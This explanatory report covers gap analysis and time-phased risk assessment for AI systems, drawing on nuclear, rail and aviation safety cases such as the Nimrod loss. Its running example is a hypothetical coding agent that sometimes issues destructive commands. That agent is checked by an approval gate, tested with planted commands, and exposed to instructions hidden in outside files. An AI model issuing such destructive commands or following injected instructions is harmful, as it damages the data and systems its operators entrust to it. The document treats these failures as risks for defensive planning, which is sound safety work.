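Another 2025 study, *Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities*, produced numbers that look like risk estimates but mean something else. Five researchers read three AI governance frameworks line by line: NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a toolkit on AI and data protection from Britain's data protection regulator, and the EU's ALTAI, a self-assessment list for trustworthy AI. They recorded a concern wherever following the text as written could weaken security, and found 136.

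The researchers rated each concern's probability from 1 to 5 and its severity from 1 to 4, then used these ratings to calculate several indices. They describe the index that attracts the most attention, the "compliance-security gap", as the share of high-risk concerns that a framework leaves unaddressed. But their definition uses only the number of concerns rated high or extremely high and the total number of concerns, not the number that a framework has addressed.

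The published scores do not match the researchers' own counts either:

| Framework | Concerns | Rated high or extremely high | Share | Published gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's framework | 78 | 49 | 63% | 69% |
| ALTAI | 28 | 17 | 61% | 75% |
| British toolkit | 30 | 19 | 63% | 80% |

On the counts, the three frameworks are almost level. The discussion of the results gives yet another gap for NIST's framework, 56 per cent.

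Another index measures the share of a framework's total risk score that comes from each type of cause, such as vague wording. These shares add up to 1, so their average depends only on the number of types. The researchers found three types in ALTAI and four in each of the other frameworks, so the averages had to be 0.33 and 0.25. They interpret ALTAI's higher average as a sign that its weaknesses are more concentrated, but the difference comes only from the number of types.

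Even without these errors, the indices would describe the quality of documents, as Stelling and colleagues' scores do. A risk estimate needs a system, a number of users or attackers, and a probability of harm, and a framework has none of these until an organisation applies it. A longer framework also gives readers more text to object to, which may partly explain why NIST's framework drew the most concerns.

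The list of concerns is more useful than the indices. The researchers agreed closely on what counted as a concern, and four industry experts reviewed a selection of the concerns. One concern is that NIST's framework refers to "acceptable limits" without defining them, which leaves testers with the same problem as the word "acceptable" in the AI Act.

### The dispute over numbers

As with risk matrices, people who favour numbers argue that the alternative relies on the same guesses but hides them. Most AI developers set a capability threshold and add safeguards when a model reaches it. Murray and colleagues object that this approach doesn't measure risk, so nobody can tell how much the safeguards reduce it or whether they are sufficient. Numbers also make disagreements easier to identify. Without them, the pilot study's two groups might both have called the risk from AI-assisted malware "moderate".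 Because the groups had to give figures, 58 and 33 per cent, the researchers could find out what they disagreed about.

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) reports that cyber insurers are also pushing strongly for risk estimates in money, which a company can weigh against its other risks.

The main objection to these estimates is false precision. Attackers rarely publish their failures, and victims often keep quiet about attacks to protect their reputations, so even the estimates of risk without AI rest on patchy data. Attackers also adapt, so models based on past incidents quickly go out of date. Biological risks are even harder to estimate. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* applies the same method to them and finds too little evidence to support a numerical minimum.

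Wisakanto and colleagues offer broad likelihood bands as a compromise, since an assessor who can't defend "3 per cent" may still be able to defend "between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100". Bands avoid some false precision, but they don't help if the true figure is outside the chosen band, and experts whose estimates differ by a factor of ten may not agree on which band to choose.

Evidence that the estimates are accurate would settle more of the dispute, but there is very little. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that no objective data connect a benchmark score to a change in any of their risk factors. Claude's agreement with the human experts on probabilities shows only that Claude can imitate expert opinion, which may be wrong.

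Researchers could test parts of the chain directly with uplift studies, which compare how well people perform a task with and without an AI model. Such a study would replace an expert's guess about one step with a measurement, and the pilot study recommends this approach over building more hacking puzzles. But uplift studies are expensive, cannot realistically include a state's best hackers, and measure only existing models.

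Until there is better evidence, a developer can check whether the disagreement affects its decision. Suppose it will add a safeguard if a model raises the chance of successful malware from 25 per cent to above 30 per cent. For a model that can solve the 244-minute puzzle, both groups' estimates are above that limit, so the developer can act without knowing which group is right. If the limit were 50 per cent, one group's estimate would be above it and the other's below, and an average of 48 per cent would be a poor reason to go without the safeguard.

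## How gaps and risk change over time

A risk estimate describes one version of a system over one period. The upper estimate of $50,000 a month for the coding agent was based on the version the company had tested, 200,000 tasks a month, and a gate that stopped at least 90 per cent of destructive attempts, but all three could change within weeks.

In a time-phased assessment, assessors judge each period or stage of a system's life separately, using the requirements, evidence, exposure and threats specific to it. The calculation for the coding agent is the same as before, but every figure now applies to a particular period.

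Gap analysis as the Pentagon practised it does not require dates. Langford and colleagues write that it "does not reflect when something will actually happen, only that it will happen". They treat development as a series of events, such as finishing one stage and starting the next, and say planners can add dates afterwards.

Putting events in order is useful for safety because "install the gate, then release the agent" still protects the company if the gate is late, whereas "release the agent on 1 March" does not. But the order alone doesn't show how long the company will operate with a gap open or how many tasks the agent will do in that time, and a risk estimate needs both.

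### A staged release

Suppose the company will accept an expected loss of up to $2,500 a month. It could release the agent in three stages, each with requirements strict enough to stay within that limit:

| | Pilot | One department | Whole company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks a month | 10,000 | 60,000 | 200,000 |
| Highest acceptable rate of destructive attempts | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 3,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
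| Clean trial tasks needed | 3,000 | 9,000 | 30,000 |
| Highest acceptable miss rate for the gate | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| Planted commands the gate must stop | 30 | 60 | 60 |
| Threats | Mistakes | Mistakes | Mistakes, and instructions hidden in outside files |
| Expected loss from mistakes | Up to $2,500 | Up to $2,500 | Up to $2,500 |

The company already has enough evidence to start the pilot, although the agent is a factor of ten short of the level it needs for full release. The pilot involves fewer tasks, which makes up for the weaker evidence. The whole-company stage needs a further estimate because the agent will then read files from outside the company.

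At 3,000 trial tasks a week, the company could start the pilot after one week, move to a department after three and release the agent to everyone after ten. That timetable assumes nothing else changes during the ten weeks.

### Requirements that rise with capability

A more capable system often needs to be safer, because people trust it with more and it can do more damage. Suppose the next version of the agent is good enough to reorganise the company's main customer database, where a serious loss would cost $500,000 instead of $50,000. To keep the expected loss at $2,500 a month with the same gate, the company would have to lower the limit on destructive attempts to 1 in 100,000. Verifying that would take 300,000 clean tasks, or nearly two years at the current rate of testing.

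The new version might well be safer than the old one. If the company verified a failure rate of 1 in 20,000, that would be half the rate the old requirement allowed but five times the rate the new one allows. The agent's failure rate would have improved steadily while the gap grew.

The company could instead cut the gate's miss rate from 5 to 0.5 per cent, which would have the same effect on expected loss. Verifying the new rate would take about 600 planted commands. This would take far less work, provided the planted commands resemble those the new version would issue.

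Developers of frontier models face the same problem, and faster progress gives them less time to solve it. According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), the evaluation group METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's researchers attributed much of the speed-up to help from AI. At that rate, if a safeguard takes six months to build, models improve as much in that time as they used to in a year.

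In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, similarly argues that investing in risk prevention is no longer enough and that developers must slow the growth of capabilities so that prevention has time to keep up. In terms of gaps, a developer can raise the verified level faster or slow the rise of the requirement. The gap shrinks only if the verified level rises faster than the requirement.

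### Evidence that expires

Test results describe the version that the testers tested. If the agent's supplier releases a new version every six weeks, and the company always switches to it and starts testing again, the evidence looks like this:

| Week | Version | Clean trials of that version | Verified level | Compared with the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10 times too high |
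| 3 | A | 9,000 | 1 in 3,000 | 3.3 times |
| 6 | A | 18,000 | 1 in 6,000 | 1.7 times |
| 7 | B | 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10 times |
| 12 | B | 18,000 | 1 in 6,000 | 1.7 times |
| 13 | C | 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10 times |

The company needs ten weeks to verify a failure rate of no more than 1 in 10,000, and each new version arrives before then, so the gap never closes, even if no trial ever fails. If the company sped up testing to 10,000 tasks a week, it would close the gap after three weeks and have three weeks of full use before the next version. It could also keep version A until it has fully tested a replacement. That would close the gap, but the older agent may lack the supplier's latest security fixes.

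Testing many versions also makes it more likely that one will pass by chance. If every version fails slightly more often than the limit allows, each has about a 5 per cent chance of completing 30,000 tasks without a failure. Over 20 versions, there is about a 64 per cent chance that at least one will pass. The company should therefore record how many versions it has tested, including the ones it rejected, because a single pass after 19 failures is poor evidence that a version meets the limit.

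Evidence can also go out of date while the system stays the same. In *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance*, Kelly and McDermid, two safety engineers at the University of York, give the example of a warning buzzer in British train cabs. A safety case may assume that drivers will act on the warning, but drivers who hear it too often may learn to cancel it without thinking.

The approval gate has the same weakness, since a person makes the final decision. Suppose the gate catches 95 per cent of such commands, and that after six busy months staff wave through one in ten of those it holds. The share that gets through rises from 5 to 14.5 per cent. Repeating the original test of the gate would not reveal this, because the software would still catch 95 per cent.

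### When evidence carries over

Discarding all the evidence after every change would be wasteful. British aviation has a more selective rule, set out in the UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Assessment of Change Safety Cases* (2021), a guide for regulators who review proposed changes to a working service. The organisation making the change has to identify every part of the system whose existing evidence the change will invalidate. A part can lose its evidence in three ways:

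- someone changes the part itself
- its surroundings change, so that it now works outside the range for which the evidence was valid
- the organisation now requires more of it, in what it does, how reliably it does it or how confident people must be

Parts that escape all three keep their evidence. Applied to a new version of the coding agent, the rule gives different answers for different parts:

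| Part | What has changed | Existing evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | The model itself | Invalid unless the company can show that the relevant behaviour is the same |
| Approval gate | Nothing in the gate, but the new agent may write its commands differently | Valid only for the kinds of command already tested |
| Backups | Nothing, if the agent has the same access | Valid |
| Staff who approve commands | The agent's explanations may be more persuasive | Doubtful |

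The gate's test results may no longer hold when the agent changes. If the old agent deleted files with a single command and the new one writes a short program to do it, the gate may never have handled such a case. The gate is the easiest to misjudge because its own code hasn't changed, so a busy manager would probably assume that the results still hold.

For the agent itself, the company can sometimes justify counting part of the old evidence. Suppose it has good reason to believe that version B fails at most twice as often as version A. Each clean trial of version A then counts as half a clean trial of version B. The 18,000 old trials count as 9,000 new ones, so the company needs 21,000 more instead of 30,000. At 3,000 a week, this takes seven weeks, which is still too long for a six-week cycle.

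Under the same assumption, version C inherits half of version B's trials and a quarter of version A's:

18,000 ÷ 2 + 18,000 ÷ 4 = 13,500

It needs 16,500 new trials, which takes five and a half weeks, so the gap closes a few days before version D appears. For later versions, the time needed falls towards four weeks. If the company could show that each version was at least as safe as the last, version B would need only 12,000 new trials, which would take four weeks.

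This reasoning depends on the "at most twice" assumption, which is hard to establish. In conventional engineering, a team can often trace which functions a change affects, but retraining a model can alter behaviour that nobody meant to change. The company could run both versions on tasks that have caused trouble before and compare how often each makes smaller mistakes, such as editing the wrong file. A large difference would be a good reason to discard the old evidence. Similar results would support the assumption, but they would not rule out a new kind of failure.

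### Growing exposure

If the agent and the gate stay the same but use doubles from 200,000 to 400,000 tasks a month, the expected loss also doubles, from $2,500 to $5,000. Both requirements are still met, so a gap analysis based only on failure rates would show no problem.

To return to $2,500, the company could require a rate of 1 in 20,000 from the agent, which would take 60,000 clean trials, or 20 weeks. It could also halve the gate's miss rate to 2.5 per cent, which would take about 120 planted commands.

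Gradual growth is easier to overlook. If use rises by 10 per cent a month from 200,000 tasks, the expected loss over the first year is about $53,000, compared with $30,000 if use stayed level. An annual review that multiplied the first month's estimate by 12 would understate the expected loss by more than 40 per cent.

The unit of exposure can change too. Suppose a newer agent does in one task what used to take ten. The company would record 90 per cent fewer tasks, although the agent might be issuing just as many commands on the same files. The limit of 1 attempt per 10,000 tasks would also cover ten times as much work as before. Counting commands or hours of work alongside tasks would reveal the change.

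Growth can bring new threats as well as more of the old ones. An agent used by six volunteers is hardly worth attacking. Once thousands of people use it and it can reach customer records, criminals have a reason to look for its weaknesses.

### Safeguards counted before they work

Plans to release a system often include safeguards that do not exist yet. In the earlier example, better backups would cut the coding agent's upper estimate from $50,000 to $5,000 a month. Suppose the company expects the backups in January, so it releases the agent to everyone at once, but the backups do not work until April. Its risk report then lists $5,000 a month when the evidence supports nothing lower than $50,000, which understates the upper estimate by a total of $135,000 over three months.

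Averaging over the uncertainty doesn't solve this. If there is a 60 per cent chance that the backups will be ready on time, the expected figure for January is $23,000, but the actual risk will be $5,000 if they are ready and $50,000 if they aren't. The company can find out which before it releases the agent.

The Civil Aviation Authority's approach is to make each stage of a change pass its own test. When an organisation introduces a change in steps, the safety case must justify every intermediate step as if it were a complete change, because people will be relying on the service throughout. For each stage, the organisation must define:

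1. the criteria for starting, including having the necessary equipment and staff available
2. what equipment and staff those are
3. the work that will take place during the stage
4. how it will decide that the work has succeeded
5. how it will return to a safe state if the change fails

Reviewers also ask whether the organisation can and will make the change as planned, because a safety case is useless if the system is never built as described. The same guide says that a part's specification should record the behaviour found through tests or analysis, rather than the behaviour its designers intended. By that standard, backups don't count until someone has restored from them.

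The company might move the coding agent from pilot to department only after the gate has stopped 60 planted commands and staff have restored a deleted database. The recovery plan might be to go back to the previous version and remove the agent's permission to change files. The company would have to keep that version and the evidence for it available.

The guide allows brief stages with weaker evidence, for example to collect data on how safely the system performs. The coding agent's pilot is one such stage. The guide says such a stage is an unsuitable baseline for judging later changes. Otherwise "no worse than the pilot" could become the standard for the whole company, even though the pilot was tolerable only because it was small.

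This approach suits changes that people can reverse, such as deploying an agent, which a company can withdraw in an afternoon. Once someone has stolen a model's weights, the developer cannot withdraw the model. The recovery plan for that stage would contain no steps, so the safeguards against theft have to work before the weights exist.

### Repairing a safety case

Unexpected changes will still happen, and someone then has to work out which conclusions remain sound. Kelly and McDermid observe that the claims in a safety case depend on one another and are often spread through long documents, so one small change can affect claims many pages away. They propose drawing the argument as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation, with the main safety claim at the top, the claims that support it below, and the evidence at the bottom. Assumptions and operating conditions appear beside the claims that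 depend on them.

They then follow five steps:

1. Recognise that something has challenged the safety case, such as a new regulation, a design change or unexpected results in service.
2. Find the requirement, evidence or assumption in the diagram that it challenges.
3. Trace upwards to every claim that might be affected. A change to an assumption may also affect all the claims beneath the one it sits beside.
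4. Decide how to repair the argument, and check whether the repair would damage anything else.
5. Make the repair, working down from the highest damaged claim to the evidence.

One worked example is a computer that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency and must respond within 5 seconds. Analysis of its code put the slowest possible response at 2.7 seconds, and the slowest response in tests was 2.4 seconds. After the safety case was accepted, engineers found a fault in the tool used for the code analysis.

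The diagram shows that this undermines one of the supports for the 5-second claim but does not affect the tests. The operator could accept the weaker argument, postpone the repair, replace the analysis with something else, or, as Kelly and McDermid prefer, run it again with a corrected tool. If the new figure were 2.9 seconds, the engineers would have to restate the claim based on the analysis, but the 5-second claim above it would still hold. The repair still matters because tests reveal only the slowest response that the testers happened to trigger, whereas a sound analysis covers responses they never saw.

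The example illustrates two ways to make a safety case last longer. One is to leave a margin between what the system needs and what the evidence supports, which Kelly and McDermid compare to a car's crumple zone. The other is to support a claim with different kinds of evidence that are unlikely to fail together. Leaving room for the coding agent's failure rate to triple would mean verifying a rate of 1 in 30,000, which would take 90,000 clean tasks. Combining different kinds of evidence, such as trial results and tight limits on the agent's permissions, would probably take less work.

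Kelly and McDermid suggest deciding on a repair by asking whether the requirement could be weaker, whether the conditions of use could be narrower, and whether more evidence is available. Of these options, only narrowing the conditions of use, for example by keeping the agent away from databases, reduces the risk itself.

They also recommend that when a company decides a change has no effect, it write down that decision and the reasons for it, such as "The new agent writes the same kinds of command, so the gate's results still apply." If the decision turns out to be wrong, investigators can then see what the company believed and which other conclusions may share the mistake.

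The company's evidence for both the agent and the gate may come from the same log checker, in which case a fault in the checker would undermine both. The diagram may not show this dependency, because Goal Structuring Notation does not necessarily show links between pieces of evidence. Engineers have to record those links separately.

### Updating the case from live data

Kelly and McDermid's method starts when someone notices a problem. Software can also detect some problems. In *Contracts-based Maintenance of Safety Cases*, Jaradat (2018) proposes taking thresholds from selected safety requirements and continually comparing them with data from the system in use. Engineers can use a mismatch to identify which part of the safety argument to re-examine.

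The coding agent's gate could supply such data. At the limit of 1 destructive attempt per 10,000 tasks, the agent would make about 20 attempts in a month of full use. The company might set an alarm at 30 attempts in a month, which an agent exactly at its limit would trigger by chance in about 2 per cent of months. If a new version were ten times worse, it would make about 200 attempts a month and trigger the alarm within five days. With the gate missing 5 per cent of attempts, the expected loss in those five days would be about $4,000.

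Live data can also verify a requirement faster than testing. Suppose the company logs 10 attempts in a month of 200,000 tasks. After allowing for the 5 per cent of attempts that the gate may miss, it could claim with 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is below about 1 in 11,000. That would verify the requirement in one month instead of ten weeks. But the company would have run the agent at full scale for that month without knowing whether it met the requirement, which is the risk the trials were meant to avoid.

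The method works best for failures that are frequent and mostly harmless. It would be no use for a failure whose first occurrence is a catastrophe. The gate also can't log what it doesn't detect. If it stopped working, the agent would appear to have become perfectly safe, so the company would need another source of data, such as a regular comparison of its files with its backups.

Fixed review dates are also useful because some changes trigger no alarm. Nuclear operators, for example, carry out a major review every ten years. An AI developer would need much shorter intervals, though how short is an open question. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) identifies when and how developers should update a safety case after deployment as a problem that still needs research.

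### Anthropic's delay

Some AI developers now tie safety decisions to stages, at least in part. Anthropic followed its 2025 pilot risk report with another in August 2026, and in November it announced a delay to pretraining, the long first phase of training in which a model learns from a very large amount of data. In the announcement, quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Anthropic said that for its next generation of models it wanted "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time". This is a gap in the sense used here, because the requirement for the next stage was higher than the level the company had reached. Anthropic therefore delayed the start by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the protection of its weights.

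Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. According to ABC News, the company will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. Anthropic has also paused launches of new models, as Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

The Civil Aviation Authority asks that the start of a stage depend on safeguards rather than the calendar. But unlike the aviation guide, the announcement gives no measurable level of security or alignment that the company must reach, so outsiders cannot tell in January whether the gap has closed or the company has just decided to proceed. One reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had merely reached a natural break between training runs. A published criterion for starting would have made that suspicion easier to test.

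The delay also postpones dangerous capabilities by less than its length suggests. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the effect and found a median postponement of only 2 to 3 days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks this is a slight underestimate. The effect is small because Anthropic delayed one training run and did not stop its research.

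The delay gives Anthropic's security team at least six more weeks before there are new weights to protect, but it gives governments, other companies and the public two to three more days to prepare for more dangerous AI. The six weeks could matter a great deal if the security team's work is nearly finished. A time-phased assessment should report both figures, because a delay that helps close one gap may do almost nothing to close another.

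Anthropic's other measure may have a larger effect on timing. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on improving future models. Lifland estimates that continuing this wait throughout the period of rapid AI-driven progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. It uses the AI Futures Project's own model, so the two results don't independently support each other. Both depend on uncertain assumptions about how much AI speeds up research.

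### Which stage to judge

Many proposals for controlling the pace of AI put the main safety judgement just before deployment. They would require a company to convince outside auditors that a model is safe to deploy, and to stop development until it had dealt with their concerns. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) argues that this may be too late. It compares the approach to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge. Even if the driver knows exactly where the edge is, the brakes may work more slowly than expected.

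Suppose a safeguard takes three months to build, and the developer expects a model to need it in two to eight months. If the developer starts work when tests reveal the dangerous capability, the model will lack the safeguard for three months. If the developer starts now, the model will lack it for at most one month. More accurate testing would not shorten either period. The developer needs a forecast of when the model will need the safeguard, and has to plan for the early end of the range.

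Westover also points out that a company can create risk without deploying anything, because thieves could steal a model, or the methods for building one, and use them elsewhere. A judgement made at deployment would come after that risk had begun.

This argument is strong against judging risk only at deployment, but weaker against judging it at every stage. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes that the law should require risk assessments, and Lifland quotes its more specific proposal that companies do one whenever they begin training a new frontier model or start using it internally. These assessments would cover security as well as the model's behaviour. They would still miss some of what concerns Westover, because a research method can be stolen before any company begins training a model with it.

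An assessment made before training has to rely on forecasts and the behaviour of earlier models, because nobody can test the new model yet. The evidence is therefore weakest when the developer has the most freedom to change its plans. Westover accepts that waiting for safety cases could hold development back for too long, which would delay AI's benefits and might let a hostile state build powerful AI first.

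## Safety cases in nuclear power, railways and aviation

Older industries have decades of experience with what happens after someone records a gap. A British nuclear operator has to close it or persuade a regulator that the cost of doing so would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The engineers who assessed the Nimrod, a British military aircraft, left two fifths of its hazards open. In 2006, 14 people died in a fire involving one of those hazards.

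### Periodic safety reviews

A nuclear power plant can run for more than forty years. During that time its parts wear out, its staff change, and engineers learn from accidents elsewhere. A plant that met every requirement when it opened can develop gaps even if nobody alters it.

Operators look for these gaps in a periodic safety review, usually every ten years. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) describes the method in its guide *Periodic Safety Review for Nuclear Power Plants* (SSG-25). Reviewers consider 14 "safety factors" in five groups: the plant, the safety analysis, performance and lessons from experience, management, and the environment.

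The Electric Power Research Institute, an American research body, outlines the procedure for a plant's equipment in *PSR Safety Factors*. Reviewers check the condition of each part that matters to safety and compare it with what the designers assumed. They then ask whether those assumptions will hold until the next review. If they have serious doubts, they propose more inspections, further analysis or a replacement. Finally, they weigh these proposals together with the results for the other safety factors in a "global assessment".

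The global assessment is needed because two tolerable gaps can be dangerous together. Suppose a reactor can go 20 minutes without cooling. Its backup pump used to start in 2 minutes but now takes 10, and a smaller night shift needs 15 minutes to notice a fault instead of 5. If only the pump were slower, cooling would return after 15 minutes. If only the staff were slower, it would return after 17. With both delays, it would return after 25 minutes, which is too late.

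Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) sets out what it expects of operators in *Periodic Safety Review (PSR)* (2022). A shortfall is a practice that doesn't match current standards or industry practice, conflicts with the plant's own documents, or fails a legal requirement. Operators also record where the plant matches good practice. They must name the standards they used and the date after which they stopped considering new ones, so a reader can tell which version of the requirement the plant met.

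The operator ranks the improvements by their importance to safety and puts them into a programme of work. If a permanent repair will take time, the plant may need a temporary measure to keep running. The operator then judges from all the findings whether the plant is fit to operate until the next review.

ONR also has its inspectors check whether the operator has carried out the recommendations of earlier reviews. The operator needs very strong arguments for leaving any undone, and the inspector may take further action. Without this check, an operator could record the same shortfall at each ten-yearly review and never fix it.

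### As low as reasonably practicable

British law requires nuclear operators to reduce risk "so far as is reasonably practicable". Guidance from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) phrases this as reducing risks to "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP, according to the UK government's *ONR post implementation review 2022 summary report* (2022).

The test goes back to Edwards v National Coal Board, a 1949 case about a coal miner's death. An employer may refuse a precaution only if the money, time or trouble it requires would be grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. The word "grossly" biases the test towards safety, so an operator may have to pay for a precaution that costs somewhat more than it is worth.

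Suppose an old plant has a lower sea wall than a modern plant would have. Each year there is a 1 in 2,000 chance that a flood will come over it, and a higher wall would cut this to 1 in 10,000. Other layers of protection would usually prevent an accident, so only 1 flood in 100 that came over the wall would release radiation, at a cost of £20 billion. The higher wall would therefore reduce the expected loss by:

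(0.0005 − 0.0001) × 0.01 × £20 billion = £80,000 a year

If the wall would cost £4 million, the answer depends on how long the plant will run:

| Remaining life | Total benefit | Cost compared with benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years | £1.6 million | 2.5 times |
| 2 years | £160,000 | 25 times |

The law sets no fixed ratio. If the operator counts a cost of more than ten times the benefit as grossly disproportionate, it has to build the wall in the first case but not in the second. Regulators don't accept such a calculation as the whole argument, and ONR's *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP* covers cost-benefit analysis in an appendix.

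Under ALARP, closing a gap and making the risk acceptable are separate matters. The plant with two years left to run may lawfully keep a sea wall that falls short of the modern standard, while a plant that meets every standard may still have to do more if someone finds a cheap way to make it safer.

The test is easy to abuse when the operator keeps postponing the plant's closure. If the operator extends the plant's life by two years ten times and repeats the calculation each time, the wall will never seem worth building, even though the plant will run without it for 20 years. A review that looks at least ten years ahead makes this harder. The operator also has an incentive to overestimate the wall's cost, which is one reason to have a regulator decide whether the operator has done enough.

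### Open findings at Hinkley Point C

ONR also assesses new reactor designs and lists findings that the operator must resolve while building and preparing the plant. In December 2020, 383 of about 700 findings (55 per cent) were still open for Hinkley Point C, a power station then under construction, according to an ONR reply that Lowry (2021) published. This was a larger share than the Nimrod's engineers left open.

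The Nimrod's open hazards were more pressing than the findings at Hinkley Point C, though there were fewer of them, because the aircraft was already flying missions. The power station had no fuel in it, so none of its findings could yet contribute to a reactor accident, and the operator had to resolve each one by a set milestone.

Milestones work only if someone enforces them. ONR (2019) describes inspectors who are in regular contact with operators, monitor how they respond to shortfalls, and escalate the matter if the response is inadequate. Their starting point for enforcement depends on how large the risk is or how serious the breach of the law is.

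### Missing knowledge about spent fuel

The US Department of Energy has used a method it calls gap analysis, though it was looking for gaps in knowledge. The United States has no permanent site for its spent nuclear fuel, so power companies will have to keep it in dry storage for much longer than planned. The department wanted to know what research it would need to show that the fuel would stay safe.

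The original study for the department, *Gap Analysis to Support Extended Storage of Used Nuclear Fuel* (Hanson, January 2012), compared the data needed to support longer storage with the data available, and ranked each gap as low, medium or high priority. Later that year, *U.S. Gap Analysis to Support Extended Storage of Used Nuclear Fuel* (Hanson and Alsaed, 2012) listed six high-priority and eleven medium-priority mechanisms that might degrade the parts of a storage system that keep it safe.

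One large gap concerned fuel that had produced more than 45 gigawatt-days of energy per tonne of uranium. Most fuel that reactors now discharge exceeds this level, but researchers had little information on its properties, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Review Of Used Nuclear Fuel Storage and Transportation Technical Gap Analyses* (2012).

A high priority in the ranking meant that a mechanism could affect safety and that researchers knew too little about it. The ranking did not estimate the chance of a leak or the harm it would do, so it did not contradict the U.S. Department of Energy's view at the time that dry storage was safe. As with the chatbot that needed 2,000 more clean tests, a lack of evidence doesn't mean that anything is wrong. But research may find a fault, in which case closing the gap will raise the risk estimate.

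To check for omissions, the department compared its gaps and priorities with lists from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a federal review board, the electricity industry's research institute and the IAEA. This is a good way to find an item that one group has overlooked, but it gives less protection against a mechanism that nobody has thought of, because all five lists would omit it. The analysis also covered only normal storage conditions, so it would not reveal what researchers needed to know about an accident.

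The department used the list to direct its research and updated it as results came in. The 2019 edition, *Gap Analysis to Guide DOE R&D in Supporting Extended Storage and Transportation*, by Teague, Saltzstein and colleagues, changed a few rankings because the earlier ones were based on research done up to 2017. Fuel in a sealed container changes slowly, so a list of research questions can stay useful for years.

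### Railways

Railway engineers also write safety cases, but the most relevant example here is not a gap analysis. *Risk and Safety in Engineering Processes* (Lucic, 2010), a doctoral thesis at City University London, reviews 14 kinds of method, from risk matrices to fault trees, but not gap analysis. Lucic uses "gaps" to mean missing pieces in his own process, which he found when he tried it on a real project and then filled with new methods.

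Lucic complained that most railway safety methods had developed in response to accidents and regulations, to help approve single products or very simple systems. A modern railway project combines software, equipment, staff and parts from different countries, and approving each part doesn't show that the whole is safe. He drew on four projects, including a model of a device that counts train axles and a scheme to increase capacity south of Manchester.

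Lucic's framework includes an initial safety analysis of a change, a fuller analysis, a check that the analysis is complete, a log of hazards and continual updates. These are steps in one analysis, and on their own they don't provide a separate judgement of risk for each stage of a project, which the aviation guide requires for transitional stages. Lucic describes the trial as very successful, and London Underground adopted the framework across its upgrade programme. Adoption is reasonable evidence that engineers found the process usable, but not that it made the railway safer.

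There is better evidence on how railway safety cases went wrong. *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) recounts testimony to Lord Cullen's inquiry into the 1999 train crash at Ladbroke Grove in London, which killed 31 people. A senior railway inspector thought it "completely ineffective" to have outside consultants write safety cases. Another witness said that auditors followed paper trails instead of checking what people were doing, and seldom asked whether the safety case was adequate.

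Haddon-Cave, a barrister who later became a judge, had found the same faults in his own inquiry into the Nimrod.

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, the Royal Air Force Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air. All 14 people on board died. The government published Haddon-Cave's findings as *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

The most likely cause was that fuel overflowed during refuelling, ran back along the outside of the aircraft and leaked into a bay containing a pipe carrying very hot air. Haddon-Cave traces the danger to three design decisions. The manufacturer fitted the pipe in about 1969. Its successor added a cooling unit fed by hot air in about 1979 and made mid-air refuelling a permanent feature in about 1989.

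The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases (MASSC)* concludes from the review that it is at least as likely as not that the aircraft had no technical failure. Comparing the aircraft with its design might therefore have revealed no gap. To find one, the engineers had to compare the design itself with a safety requirement, such as keeping fuel away from anything hot enough to ignite it.

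From September 2002, military regulations required a safety case that identified, assessed and reduced potentially catastrophic hazards. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, did the first two phases of the Nimrod aircraft's safety case, and a Ministry of Defence project team did the third. The defence company QinetiQ was the independent adviser. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to an extract from the Nimrod review in *Normalisation of deviance* (London Review of Books).

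The safety case was wrong about basic facts. The Military Aviation Authority lists several errors:

| Claim in the safety case | The actual aircraft |
|---|---|
| A system would detect and put out a fire in the area | The area had neither fire detection nor fire suppression |
| The hot pipe was in use only while the engines started | Crews used it throughout the flight |
| Insulation kept the surface of the hot pipes cooler | The insulation had gaps, was in poor condition in places and was missing in others |
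| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | The fleet had 30 such leaks a year in 1988 |

Anyone with the maintenance records could have caught the last error. If the figure applied to a whole aircraft, 30 leaks a year would mean 30 million flying hours a year, which would require about 3,400 Nimrods flying day and night. Haddon-Cave thinks people had grown so used to leaks that they stopped treating them as a warning.

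BAE Systems left 40 per cent of the hazards "Open" and 30 per cent "Unclassified". These groups overlapped, so the figures can't be added. The hot pipe, hazard H73, was in both.

Recording H73 as open was correct, since nobody had properly assessed it, but failures followed. According to Haddon-Cave, BAE Systems gave the impression at handover meetings in 2004 that it had finished the task, and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained open. QinetiQ signed off the work without reading any of BAE's reports. The project team then had to judge the outstanding risks itself, and rated H73 "Tolerable".

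In its *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009), BAE Systems apologised and accepted full responsibility for failings in how it had applied its own procedures.

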